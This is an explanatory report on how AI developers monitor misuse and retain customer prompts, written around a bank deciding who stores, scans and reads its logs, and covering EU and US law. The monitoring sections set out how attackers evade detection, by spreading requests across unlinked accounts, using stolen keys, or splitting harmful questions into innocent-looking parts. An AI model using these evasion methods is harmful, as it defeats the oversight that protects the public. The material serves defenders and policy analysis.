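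A May 2026 case shows both the strength of single-request detection and the effect of zero data retention. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering a virus. Although the classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, Anthropic investigated because the application mentioned a military research institute. It traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide content, but its developers built it using Claude outside that service, which seems to have given Anthropic much of its information. The operator returned within days of being banned, and its users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

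A single request was enough to start this investigation. The missing content mattered later, when Anthropic wanted to know what else the researchers had asked and whether they were still asking it.

### Why a weak signal needs a second look

Weak evidence of misuse adds up over many requests. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of benign requests and 5% of malicious ones. Each account sends 200 requests, and the developer's system raises an alarm when an account reaches seven flags. A benign account averages two flags and a malicious one ten, but some benign accounts will reach seven by chance and raise false alarms.

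The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur over many chances, gives a good approximation of how much the counts vary. If λ is the average number of flags, then

P(seven or more flags) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + λ³/3! + λ⁴/4! + λ⁵/5! + λ⁶/6!)

| Account | Requests | Average flags (λ) | Chance of an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 200 | 2 | 0.45% |
| Malicious | 200 | 10 | 87% |
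| One of ten accounts sharing the malicious work | 20 | 1 | 0.008% |

Malicious accounts are rare, so most of the system's alarms would be false even though the rates in the first two rows look good. If 100 of a million accounts are malicious, the system catches 87 of them and raises about 4,500 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 53 is real, so a developer that banned every flagged account would mostly ban innocent customers.

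Raising the threshold to ten flags would catch 54 malicious accounts with about 46 false alarms, which is far better. But this assumes that all benign accounts draw flags at the same low rate, and real ones don't. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged whole groups of similar conversations, including advice on job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Someone who asks about these things once will probably ask again and be flagged again.

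Suppose one benign account in a hundred belongs to someone, such as a security tester, whose legitimate work draws flags 5% of the time. That makes 10,000 accounts, and about 5,400 of them would reach ten flags, compared with 54 malicious ones. No threshold on the number of flags can separate the two groups, because they draw flags at the same rate. A person or a more careful automated system has to look at what the accounts are doing.

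The developer can count flags from the classifier's stored results without keeping any prompts, but it needs the text of the requests when the alarm goes off. If the alarm goes off at the seventh flag and 5% of requests are flagged, that takes 140 requests on average. Someone who sends five requests a day reaches 140 in four weeks, close to the 30 days for which Anthropic keeps content from its most capable models. If the developer has deleted the text by then, a reviewer can only watch what the account does next.

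### One campaign on ten accounts

If the attacker divides the same 200 requests among ten accounts, each account sends 20 and receives one flag on average. The chance that any of the ten reaches seven flags is about 0.08%, down from 87% when one account sent all 200.

A lower threshold doesn't solve this. If the alarm goes off at three flags, each of the ten accounts has an 8% chance of triggering it, but 32% of ordinary accounts with 200 requests would trigger it too, causing more than 320,000 false alarms.

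If the developer knew that the ten accounts belonged together, it could add up their flags, which would restore the average of ten flags and the 87% chance of an alarm. Shared payment details or similar prompts might reveal the link, but they might also lead the developer to link unrelated customers by mistake. Ten unrelated customers with 200 requests each collect about 20 flags together, so treating them as one person would almost certainly raise a false alarm.

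A stolen key produces the reverse problem, because one account then contains requests from two parties. If the bank sends 10,000 requests, it can expect about 100 false flags, and the total will often vary by ten by chance. A thief who adds 200 malicious requests contributes about ten flags, so the total looks normal. The developer has to notice that a few of the requests are unlike the rest.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used mathematical analysis and simulations to study account linking in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. If a monitor can group all the requests that serve one harmful task, it can stop the task. If nothing reliably links the attacker's identities, the monitor may have to block many honest users to get strong protection. The researchers tested ten defences, with blocking limited to 1% of benign requests resembling the attacker's and 0.5% of unrelated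 traffic. Each defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits.

In Sun and colleagues' model, the defender had trouble even with access to the whole history of prompts and metadata. Retention therefore helps less against an attacker with many unconnected accounts than the developers' arguments suggest. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defender also needs something such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts. Anthropic takes a similar view of biology, where it wants evidence of who the users and their institutions are as well as stored data. An established bank can provide this evidence more easily than an anonymous account holder. The bank's requests already arrive under one known name, and the main remaining risk is that a thief uses that name.

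### Learning from aggregates

A bank might ask whether the developer could make do with statistics about its traffic. Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, is meant to reveal how people use Claude without anyone reading their conversations. It works in stages:

- A model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic and language.
- Software converts the topic into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar topics close together, and groups neighbouring conversations into clusters.
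- A model writes a title and summary for each cluster, and the system arranges the clusters from broad categories down to narrow ones.

To protect privacy, Clio's models are instructed to leave out private details, and the system discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes any remaining summaries that contain private information. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final clusters. In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

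These safeguards offer no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits what an output can reveal about any one person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries. The bank shouldn't assume that a summary is harmless just because it contains no names.

Clio is good at finding patterns nobody thought to look for. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and its staff then used Clio to look for unexpected risks in the new conversations. Comparing Clio's clusters with classifier results also revealed the false flags on job applications and Dungeons & Dragons.

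But the minimum cluster size makes a lone attacker harder to catch. The malicious account in the calculation would either land in a small cluster, which Clio discards, or be hidden in a large one among thousands of innocent users asking about similar things. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse. It also can't establish what a user intends or prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

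For safety work, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. This removes some of the protections that would reassure the bank. Using Clio this way, Anthropic found a network of accounts producing keywords to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the cluster showed many accounts asking for the same thing. Designated staff investigated before Anthropic removed the accounts.

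Clio also needs the conversations themselves as input. Aggregation reduces how much of the text people read, but the developer still has to store it until the analysis runs. Anthropic excluded organisations with zero-retention agreements from the safety analysis, so it learned nothing from Clio about misuse in their conversations.

Newer systems are designed to produce specific warnings without showing the developer's staff the text. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a public beta in which automated monitoring analyses conversations in storage that the customer controls. The alerts contain no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team investigates them. Unlike an aggregate, these alerts can be about a single pattern of suspicious requests.

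### How much rests on the developers' word

Most of the case evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in persuading customers to accept monitoring. After the September report, one user on X complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified", according to The National (2026). That complaint is fair for part of the evidence. Anthropic selected the cases as its most notable and novel ones, so they can't be used to estimate how common this misuse is, and they leave out any misuse it didn't find.

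Outsiders have corroborated some of it. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, tipped Anthropic off about a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of people involved. A tip from OpenAI led to a network in Kenya. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own report on a malware delivery method that a Russian espionage group used against hotel guests. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a surveillance vendor's product in 2023, and Anthropic later observed similar capabilities in an operation it linked to the vendor.

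This is good evidence that several of the operations were real, but weaker evidence that Anthropic needed stored prompts to catch them. The Central African and Kenyan investigations began with outside information, not with detection by Anthropic's automated systems. Still, a tip about past activity is much easier to check if the prompts from that time still exist.

The retention rule covers only Anthropic's most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable. But apart from one distillation campaign, the misuse in the September report involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, for which the previous retention terms still apply. Anthropic is in effect predicting that people will try the same things with stronger models and do more damage. That seems likely, but stronger safeguards may also push attackers towards weaker models. Classifiers, for example, confined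 one researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest class of models.

Academic research independently supports the general argument. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models can't answer. GPT-5 answered about 1% of fifty biology questions correctly when asked directly, and about 51% when the researchers split the questions into innocent-looking parts. Each part was also much harder to recognise as harmful on its own. Defences that tracked a user's requests over time showed promise. However, the study used multiple-choice questions in a laboratory, and a real campaign could be easier or harder to detect.

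Brown and colleagues also cite press reports about a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT several separate questions, none of them directly about how to build a bomb.

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic on the need to look across requests, and says that checking each request separately can miss repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts. This agreement is also useful evidence because OpenAI is competing for customers who dislike Anthropic's retention rule, and could have told them that checking each request is enough. The two companies still disagree about human review, so the evidence for looking across requests is stronger than the evidence for letting the developer's employees read them.

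A direct test would compare detection with and without stored content. Testers could plant simulated campaigns in ordinary traffic, some on one account, some spread across ten and some on a borrowed key. They could run classifiers and metadata checks alone, then add automated analysis of stored text, and finally add human review. The bank could learn what it gains by letting someone keep its prompts by comparing how many campaigns were caught and how many innocent accounts were flagged at each stage.

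## Checking what the law requires each side to record, share or protect

The bank in this example lends in both the EU and the United States. The law settles some of the division of oversight between the bank and the developer before they start negotiating. European law assigns responsibility for certain logs and gives banks strong audit rights over their suppliers, while American supervisors mostly give advice. Confidentiality rules limit what information the bank may send to the developer, and a statute or court order can override a promise to delete that information.

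### Logs under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk uses, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness. A tool that only prepares files for a loan officer might not count as high-risk, but it does if it profiles the applicants. The Act defines the "provider" of an AI system as the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds a loan assistant on Claude is therefore both provider and deployer of the assistant, and Anthropic is the provider of the general-purpose model underneath. Being an American company doesn't exempt Anthropic. The scope article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are established.

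Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can monitor it and identify risks. The article lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, and it doesn't mention prompts or responses. The bank could record which file the assistant processed at 10:14, which model version it used, and that the loan officer overrode the result, without recording the client's salary. But this log would do little to help someone investigate why the summary left out a second mortgage.

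Article 16, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to keep these logs "when under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* likewise requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A bank keeps them with the records that financial services law already requires.

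The duty covers only logs under the bank's control, so the Act doesn't oblige the bank to obtain logs that only the developer holds. The bank also can't rely on the developer's store, because the developer keeps logs for 30 days, far short of the six-month minimum. If the two sides agree to move the record of the bank's traffic into the bank's own storage, the bank gains control of it. The six-month minimum may then apply if the record counts as a log of the high-risk system.

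Article 26 also requires a bank that bought its loan system from a software company to report any serious incident immediately to that company, then to any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, the bank must stop using it and inform the software company and the authority. The bank can meet its general duty to monitor the system by following its financial governance rules, but it must still report incidents.

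These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the December 2027 date, which was originally 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

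Systems already in service before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches its loan assistant in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging rules for some time. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model with a new version would count as a significant change, which matters for banks that update every few months.

### What developers owe those who build on their models

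The duties on general-purpose models took effect earlier, on 2 August 2025, under *Article 113, EU AI Act*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus did not defer them.

Article 53 requires the developer to give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum, which includes the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data. The developer may protect its trade secrets. It must also publish a summary of the training content, though the summary doesn't have to show what licence covered each source. It must keep fuller technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

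Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations to have. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately attacking them. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models from theft. European law lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, but it doesn't give the bank a right to such access.

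The Omnibus also strengthened Article 25. If the bank starts using a general-purpose assistant to score applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider must cooperate. Under the amended text, that cooperation includes providing adequate technical documentation, warning about known limitations and failure modes, and giving "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation".

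The original provider can avoid all this by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a careful developer may well put this in its standard terms. But if a bank builds its high-risk system on a bought-in model, a separate paragraph requires the bank and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of both duties punishable by fines, which the Act caps at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies. Both duties fall under the same postponed chapter, but the bank can already use them as a checklist for its next contract.

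National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes, they can use those powers only in member states that have set up an authority.

### Audit rights over technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and gives European banks their strongest rights against a supplier. Every contract for technology services must specify where the supplier processes data and how the bank gets its data back if the supplier fails. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit.

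A bank could use these rights to send an inspector to check whether the developer has kept a promise of deletion. The developer may object that the inspector would see other customers' data, and DORA lets the parties agree on another form of assurance where other clients' rights are affected. That exception will matter a lot for a model that serves thousands of companies from the same machines. DORA also has no provision on weights, and it is hard to interpret a right to inspect the supplier's systems as permission to take away its main product.

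European supervisors can also oversee critical suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon therefore gets it from a supervised cloud provider, although Claude's developer, Anthropic, is not on the list. The bank's contract must specify what Amazon may subcontract.

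The American rules are much weaker. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes the April guidance on model risk that replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance cannot be enforced and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI, but the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of it.

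In November, OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. It uses the administration's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". Its sixteen components include vendor risk, documentation and auditability. Under the framework, a bank's controls "could increase" with the harm that a failure or misuse might cause. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no enforceable requirements, but in it the OCC invites banks to consider who keeps the new data that prompts, outputs and logs create. Bank staff can show a vendor the questions an examiner may ask, but they can't say that the law requires the vendor to answer them.

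The agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties encourages banks to negotiate audit rights and access to data, but recognises that some banks lack the bargaining power to get them. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) still treats the guidance as the reference point, and sets out four trade groups' recommendations on how supervision of suppliers should develop. Regulators have a firmer right under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them examine many services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself.

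### What the bank may send to the developer

European data protection law (the GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data for the controller. The bank is normally the controller of its client files. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says Anthropic is the processor on its own API and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, including when Azure hosts the model. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud provider is the processor.

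A processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, return or delete the data when the service ends, and submit to audits by the controller. This audit right applies whether or not the function is critical, so it covers some cases that DORA's stronger right doesn't.

Misuse monitoring is hard to classify under this scheme. The developer is plausibly acting for the bank when it looks for a thief using the bank's API key, but it has its own purpose when it keeps the bank's prompts to protect other organisations from attack. The GDPR treats a processor that sets its own purposes as a controller, so the developer would then need its own legal ground for keeping them, probably its legitimate interests, and the bank would need one for handing them over. The contract can settle some of this by specifying what monitoring the bank instructs the developer to do, but it can't make the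 developer a processor just by calling it one.

Data protection law also limits the bank's own tests. The bank may need data on ethnicity to check whether the model treats ethnic groups differently, and the GDPR gives such data special protection. The Omnibus now lets deployers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

The American health privacy law HIPAA allows a developer to handle a hospital's patient records if it signs a business associate agreement. The developer may then use the records only as the agreement and the law permit. HIPAA doesn't require the developer to delete prompts immediately, and Anthropic offers its HIPAA arrangement separately from zero data retention. The two arrangements cover different features. The tool that fetches web pages is eligible for zero retention but not for HIPAA coverage,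 and a zero-retention arrangement doesn't block the tool. A hospital could therefore send patient data through a working feature that its business associate agreement doesn't cover.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client, but sharing them with an outsider can end that protection. American courts often make an exception for vendors that help a lawyer and are bound to secrecy, but it is less certain to cover a vendor whose staff read the text for the vendor's own purposes. A guide from the Illinois ARDC, the state body that disciplines lawyers, warns that providers may keep separate logs for abuse monitoring even when the model runs under zero retention, and that human moderators may read them. The guide says systems with these logs disabled are generally more suitable for sensitive material. If the lawyer uses an application built on someone else's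 API, the application's supplier controls that setting.

In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act lets a bank share clients' non-public personal information with service providers and to prevent fraud, but limits what the recipient may do with it. Bank security rules require the bank to choose and oversee these providers with care. But federal law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report about a client, and examination reports remain the supervisor's property. The fraud team should keep both kinds of report out of its prompts unless the bank's lawyers have approved the arrangement.

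### What overrides a promise of deletion

American law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they know about it. Since 2024 they have had to preserve the reported content for a year. OpenAI accordingly keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for manual review and reporting, even under zero data retention.

Anthropic lists flagged content and legal holds as exceptions to both its older zero-retention arrangement and its HIPAA arrangement. "Flagged content" could cover much more than the reporting statute does. The bank should ask which flags lead to storage, how long the text is kept and who reads it, because Anthropic sets these terms by policy and the bank may be able to change them.

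A court order can require a developer to keep much more data. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and it later argued that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT answers that were evidence in the case. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI objected, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

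The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and API customers on standard terms, including any bank on the standard 30-day terms. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. The zero-retention customers were unaffected for practical as well as legal reasons, because OpenAI had never stored their logs. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September, 136 days after the order. By then, OpenAI could have held about 166 days of responses where it normally held 30.

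After the order ended, OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. In a separate dispute, the court required OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, although these came from consumers, not business customers.

This case weakens the assurance that content will exist for only 30 days. Anthropic's retention rule for its Fable models creates a store of content that a court could order preserved in the same way, in a lawsuit unrelated to the bank. If the bank holds the content, an order against the developer is less likely to cover it, but the bank then has to preserve it for its own lawsuits. American courts can also require a party to produce records that it controls but does not physically hold, so a bank with a contractual right to fetch logs from its developer may have to use that right when a rejected applicant sues.

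### Neither a right to weights nor a general duty to monitor

None of these laws gives a deployer a right to a copy of the weights. The closest provision is the "targeted technical access" in Article 25, which the developer could satisfy with a test interface. A bank that wants to run white-box tests has to negotiate with the developer for the access it needs.

These laws also don't impose a general duty on developers to monitor their customers. The American reporting statute explicitly states that it doesn't require providers to monitor users or search for illegal material. Article 55 comes closer to such a duty, because a developer can hardly reduce the risks from a model's use without knowing something about that use, but it doesn't require developers to read or store prompts.

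A narrower European rule, in effect since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists abuse detection among the possible safeguards, and suggests that providers who keep control of a system might track and report misuse within the limits of privacy law. Ignoring this would be risky for a developer of image tools, but it has little bearing on a bank that uses a text model to summarise loan files.

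Anthropic's demand for 30 days of content is therefore a condition of sale. Unlike a statute, the bank can negotiate it, but the bank may have to do without the strongest models if negotiations fail.

| Record | Who must keep or provide it | For how long | Who may demand it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system (EU, from December 2027 for credit) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least six months | The authority supervising the system |
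| Documentation of a general-purpose model (EU, in force) | Developer | Article 53 sets no period but requires updates | The AI Office; companies building on the model get a shorter version |
| Access for audits of critical technology services (EU, in force) | Supplier, under its contract | While the contract runs | The bank, its auditor and its supervisor |
| Evidence of how a processor handles personal data (EU, in force) | Developer or cloud provider | No fixed period | The bank, and data protection authorities |
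| HIPAA policies and security records (US, in force) | Hospital and developer | Six years | The US health department |
| Information used to assess a consumer's loan application (US, in force) | Bank | 25 months after it notifies the applicant of the decision | Bank supervisors |
| Reported child sexual abuse material (US, in force) | Developer | One year | Law enforcement, through legal process |
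| Anything covered by a preservation order | Whoever the court names | Until the court lifts the order | The parties, on the court's terms |
| Ordinary prompts and responses | Gap: no general duty on the developer to keep or monitor them | Set by contract | Set by contract, unless a court or an authority intervenes |
| The weights | Gap: no duty to give the deployer a copy | None | The deployer has no right to them |

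## Deciding who keeps the logs, who scans them and who reads them

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that somebody has to store prompts and responses, but different organizations can store the text, scan it and read it. In June 2026, Anthropic took on all three jobs for its most capable models. By November, a bank could store the text in its own cloud account, let Anthropic's software scan it, and have its own security staff investigate what the software found.

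*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* lists three questions for anyone who sends private data to an AI service: where the company stores the data, how long it keeps them, and what it does with them. The bank should also ask who gets the alert when a scan finds something, and who can then suspend the account.

Suppose a bank's loan officer asks an AI model to summarise a client's file. The same afternoon, a thief who has copied the bank's API key uses the model to look for weaknesses in a retailer's network. Both requests arrive under the bank's name, and what happens to them next depends on who keeps the logs.

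### What zero data retention leaves out

Under the arrangement Anthropic now calls Legacy ZDR, the model answers the loan officer and Anthropic stores neither the file nor the summary. The thief's requests leave no text either, so nobody can read them together later.

The consultancy Convective warns in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* that zero data retention is one name for several promises, each with its own conditions. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, the arrangement is turned on for one organisation at a time, so a new subsidiary with its own organisation doesn't inherit it. The arrangement also excludes the Console, a web page where staff can try out prompts, and the Files API, which keeps an uploaded document until someone deletes it or it expires. A loan officer who pastes a client's file into the Console gets no warning that the arrangement doesn't apply there. Anthropic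 tells customers not to rely on the API to block features that the arrangement doesn't cover.

OpenAI's zero data retention has similar gaps. Batch jobs, uploaded files and fine-tuning store customer data even when the setting is on. For the services it does cover, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate calculations on its GPU servers for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same long prompt twice.

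The exception most likely to surprise a bank covers flagged content. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the prompts and responses for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention. Suppose the bank sends 10,000 requests a day and the classifiers wrongly flag 1% of them. If Anthropic kept these for the full two years, it would accumulate 73,000. The real rate may be far lower, but the bank should ask what it is before telling clients that nobody stores their files.

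### Anthropic keeps the logs

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. It introduced the 30-day rule on 9 June, along with Claude Fable 5, and applied the rule to every platform that sold the model.

A bank with zero data retention has to turn on storage for a workspace, a separate compartment of its account, or requests to Fable 5 return an error. Its other workspaces can stay as they were, so the bank could use Fable 5 to write software and process its client files with a less capable model that doesn't require storage.

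If the bank does send client files to Fable, the loan officer's request goes through these steps:

- The model answers, and Anthropic stores the prompt and the response.
- Automated systems analyse the stored text together with the bank's other requests. This can reveal, for instance, someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through.
- If the systems flag the text, an approved reviewer may open it.
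- A log records each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and the reviewers can't alter or suppress the entry.
- Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

In the June version of its policy, Anthropic described 30 days as a minimum and said it would keep text longer during a safety investigation. In its current article on the rule, Anthropic does not fully list what, besides a flag, can lead to human review.

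This arrangement gives Anthropic a good chance of stopping the thief. Its systems can connect the requests about the retailer, and a reviewer can read them, see that they have nothing to do with lending, revoke the key and warn the bank. But the thief's requests are mixed with the loan officer's, so the reviewer may have to open some client files to tell the two apart.

The access log stops a reviewer from hiding what they opened, but the bank can't determine from it whether the reviewer had a good reason. The bank may not be able to see the log at all, because Anthropic offers audit logs of staff access and customer-managed keys only to "eligible" organisations.

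CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That overstates the law, since the GDPR lets a processor store personal data under suitable terms. The customer complaints that Anthropic collected are more specific and more convincing. A company that lets another firm hold its data has to notify its own customers and amend their contracts. Many companies also have rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and they have already trained and cleared their own people for that work.

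Anthropic replied that it had never wanted the data for training and that most of these companies accepted the safety argument. It still changed the arrangement in September. For some months, until the replacement was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention, but only for their own internal business applications. That seems a reasonable risk with a known customer such as an established bank, although a thief with the bank's key would also have been able to use Fable without the text being stored.

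### Amazon keeps the logs

When a bank uses Fable through Amazon Bedrock, a loan officer's request goes to Amazon's machines, and the model answers there. Amazon, which already stores much of the bank's other data, is responsible for storage and review. Anthropic confirms that retained data stay in AWS.

The bank controls this through a retention mode. Setting it to "none" prevents all storage, while "default" applies each model's own policy, which can mean no storage for one model and 30 days for another. Under "default", a developer at the bank who changes the model name in a line of code may therefore start storing client files without changing the retention setting.

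A third mode, "provider_data_share", lets Bedrock keep the bank's traffic and share it with the model's developer. AWS requires this mode for certain models. The mode is hard to reconcile with the assurance that retained data stay in AWS, unless the bank gives a permission that nobody uses for the Claude models. The bank should find out which mode its account uses and get Amazon to confirm in writing what Anthropic receives.

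InfoQ (2026) reports that the launch went badly for security teams. The command that changes the retention mode went live at the same minute as the models, without advance notice. Administrators could block data sharing company-wide, but AWS had put the instructions in a subsection of its documentation and hadn't announced them. Farris, one of the critics, complained, "The guardrail didn't even get a footnote." AWS also logged changes to the setting under a different heading from other Bedrock activity. If the bank's alarms covered only the usual heading, an employee could have switched on sharing without the security team noticing.

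Leaving the logs with the cloud provider has another drawback for a bank that wants to check the model itself. For some models, AWS keeps text for safety review even when the bank's software has asked it not to store the response, and the bank can't retrieve that copy. Unless the bank kept its own copy, it has no record of what the model told the loan officer.

Amazon has the text and the staff to investigate the thief, and it controls the bank's access to Bedrock. Anthropic depends on Amazon to investigate well. If the thief also has a key for Anthropic's own API, each company holds only part of the evidence.

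### The bank keeps the logs and Anthropic scans them

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September 2026, after working with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. A public beta followed in November. Pogorelec reports that customers could by then use EFS through Anthropic's own API, Amazon and Google, and that support for Microsoft's Foundry was planned.

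The bank first sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own access rules and, if it likes, its own encryption key. The loan officer's request then goes to the model as usual. Anthropic transfers the prompt and the response to the bank's storage, in a form it calls "Sealed Safety Data", and keeps no copy once the transfer is complete. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this text for work on cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of a stolen login.

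If the systems detect the requests about the retailer's network, they create a Safety Case, an alert that leaves out the text of the requests. The bank's security team can get the alert from the bank's storage or through an API and load it into the software they use for other security alerts. The team then reads the stored requests, sees that no loan officer would write them, and cancels the key.

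This works very well when a key is stolen, because the bank knows what its staff normally do, can read its clients' files without breaking any promise to them, and has a strong reason to stop the thief.

EFS has three parts, all of which Anthropic makes optional: storage in the customer's account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A bank that adopted the storage but forgot about the review setting could therefore have EFS and still be subject to review by Anthropic's employees.

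Before the announcement, Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that a copy kept in the customer's cloud is still compulsory. That's correct, and Anthropic's name for the arrangement, "EFS ZDR", obscures it. In Anthropic's documentation, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. The arrangement is an improvement for a bank that mainly worries about an outsider holding its files, but not for a law firm that wants no record to exist anywhere.

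### What Anthropic learns from a Safety Case

Anthropic's employees can't review the conversations, according to Pogorelec, and the company says the flags "go directly to the customer". But it doesn't say in the announcement whether its staff also get a copy of the case, or a notice with the customer's name and the type of misuse.

There are some reasons to think Anthropic learns something about the cases. The security chief of Wells Fargo says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that Anthropic runs the detection. Its software must therefore produce a case before the bank can receive it. If Anthropic also runs the API from which customers fetch cases, its systems must hold them for at least a short time. A company that operates a detector would also normally count how often it goes off. And since Anthropic keeps the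 results of its single-request classifiers, it probably knows that someone at the bank sent a suspicious request, even if it doesn't learn about the pattern across requests.

Anthropic may learn less on Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, because the cloud provider runs the safeguards there and keeps all the data in its own environment.

The two-year rule for flagged content makes this harder to determine. Anthropic applies the rule "even with ZDR", on the same page that lists EFS as a form of ZDR, yet it also promises to keep no copy after the transfer. The rule may be meant only for the older arrangement, but the page doesn't exempt EFS. A customer group quoted in the announcement says eight of its members worked with Anthropic to define, among other things, "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". A bank needs to see those conditions, but the announcement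 doesn't include them.

It also doesn't specify who can suspend an account. Anthropic can stop serving a customer of its own API, but it isn't clear whether a Safety Case can lead to that, or how Anthropic would decide without the text.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI answers these questions more directly. It previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026, the day before Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let customers hold their own logs. Convective says the rollout began on 22 September. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper in September, and its API documentation now refers customers to one.

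In the version with zero data retention, the bank sets up storage that it controls. The loan officer's prompt and the model's answer stay there, and OpenAI's automated systems examine them along with related requests. If the systems find the thief, the bank gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate with its own records, and can send OpenAI some of the text if it wants to appeal.

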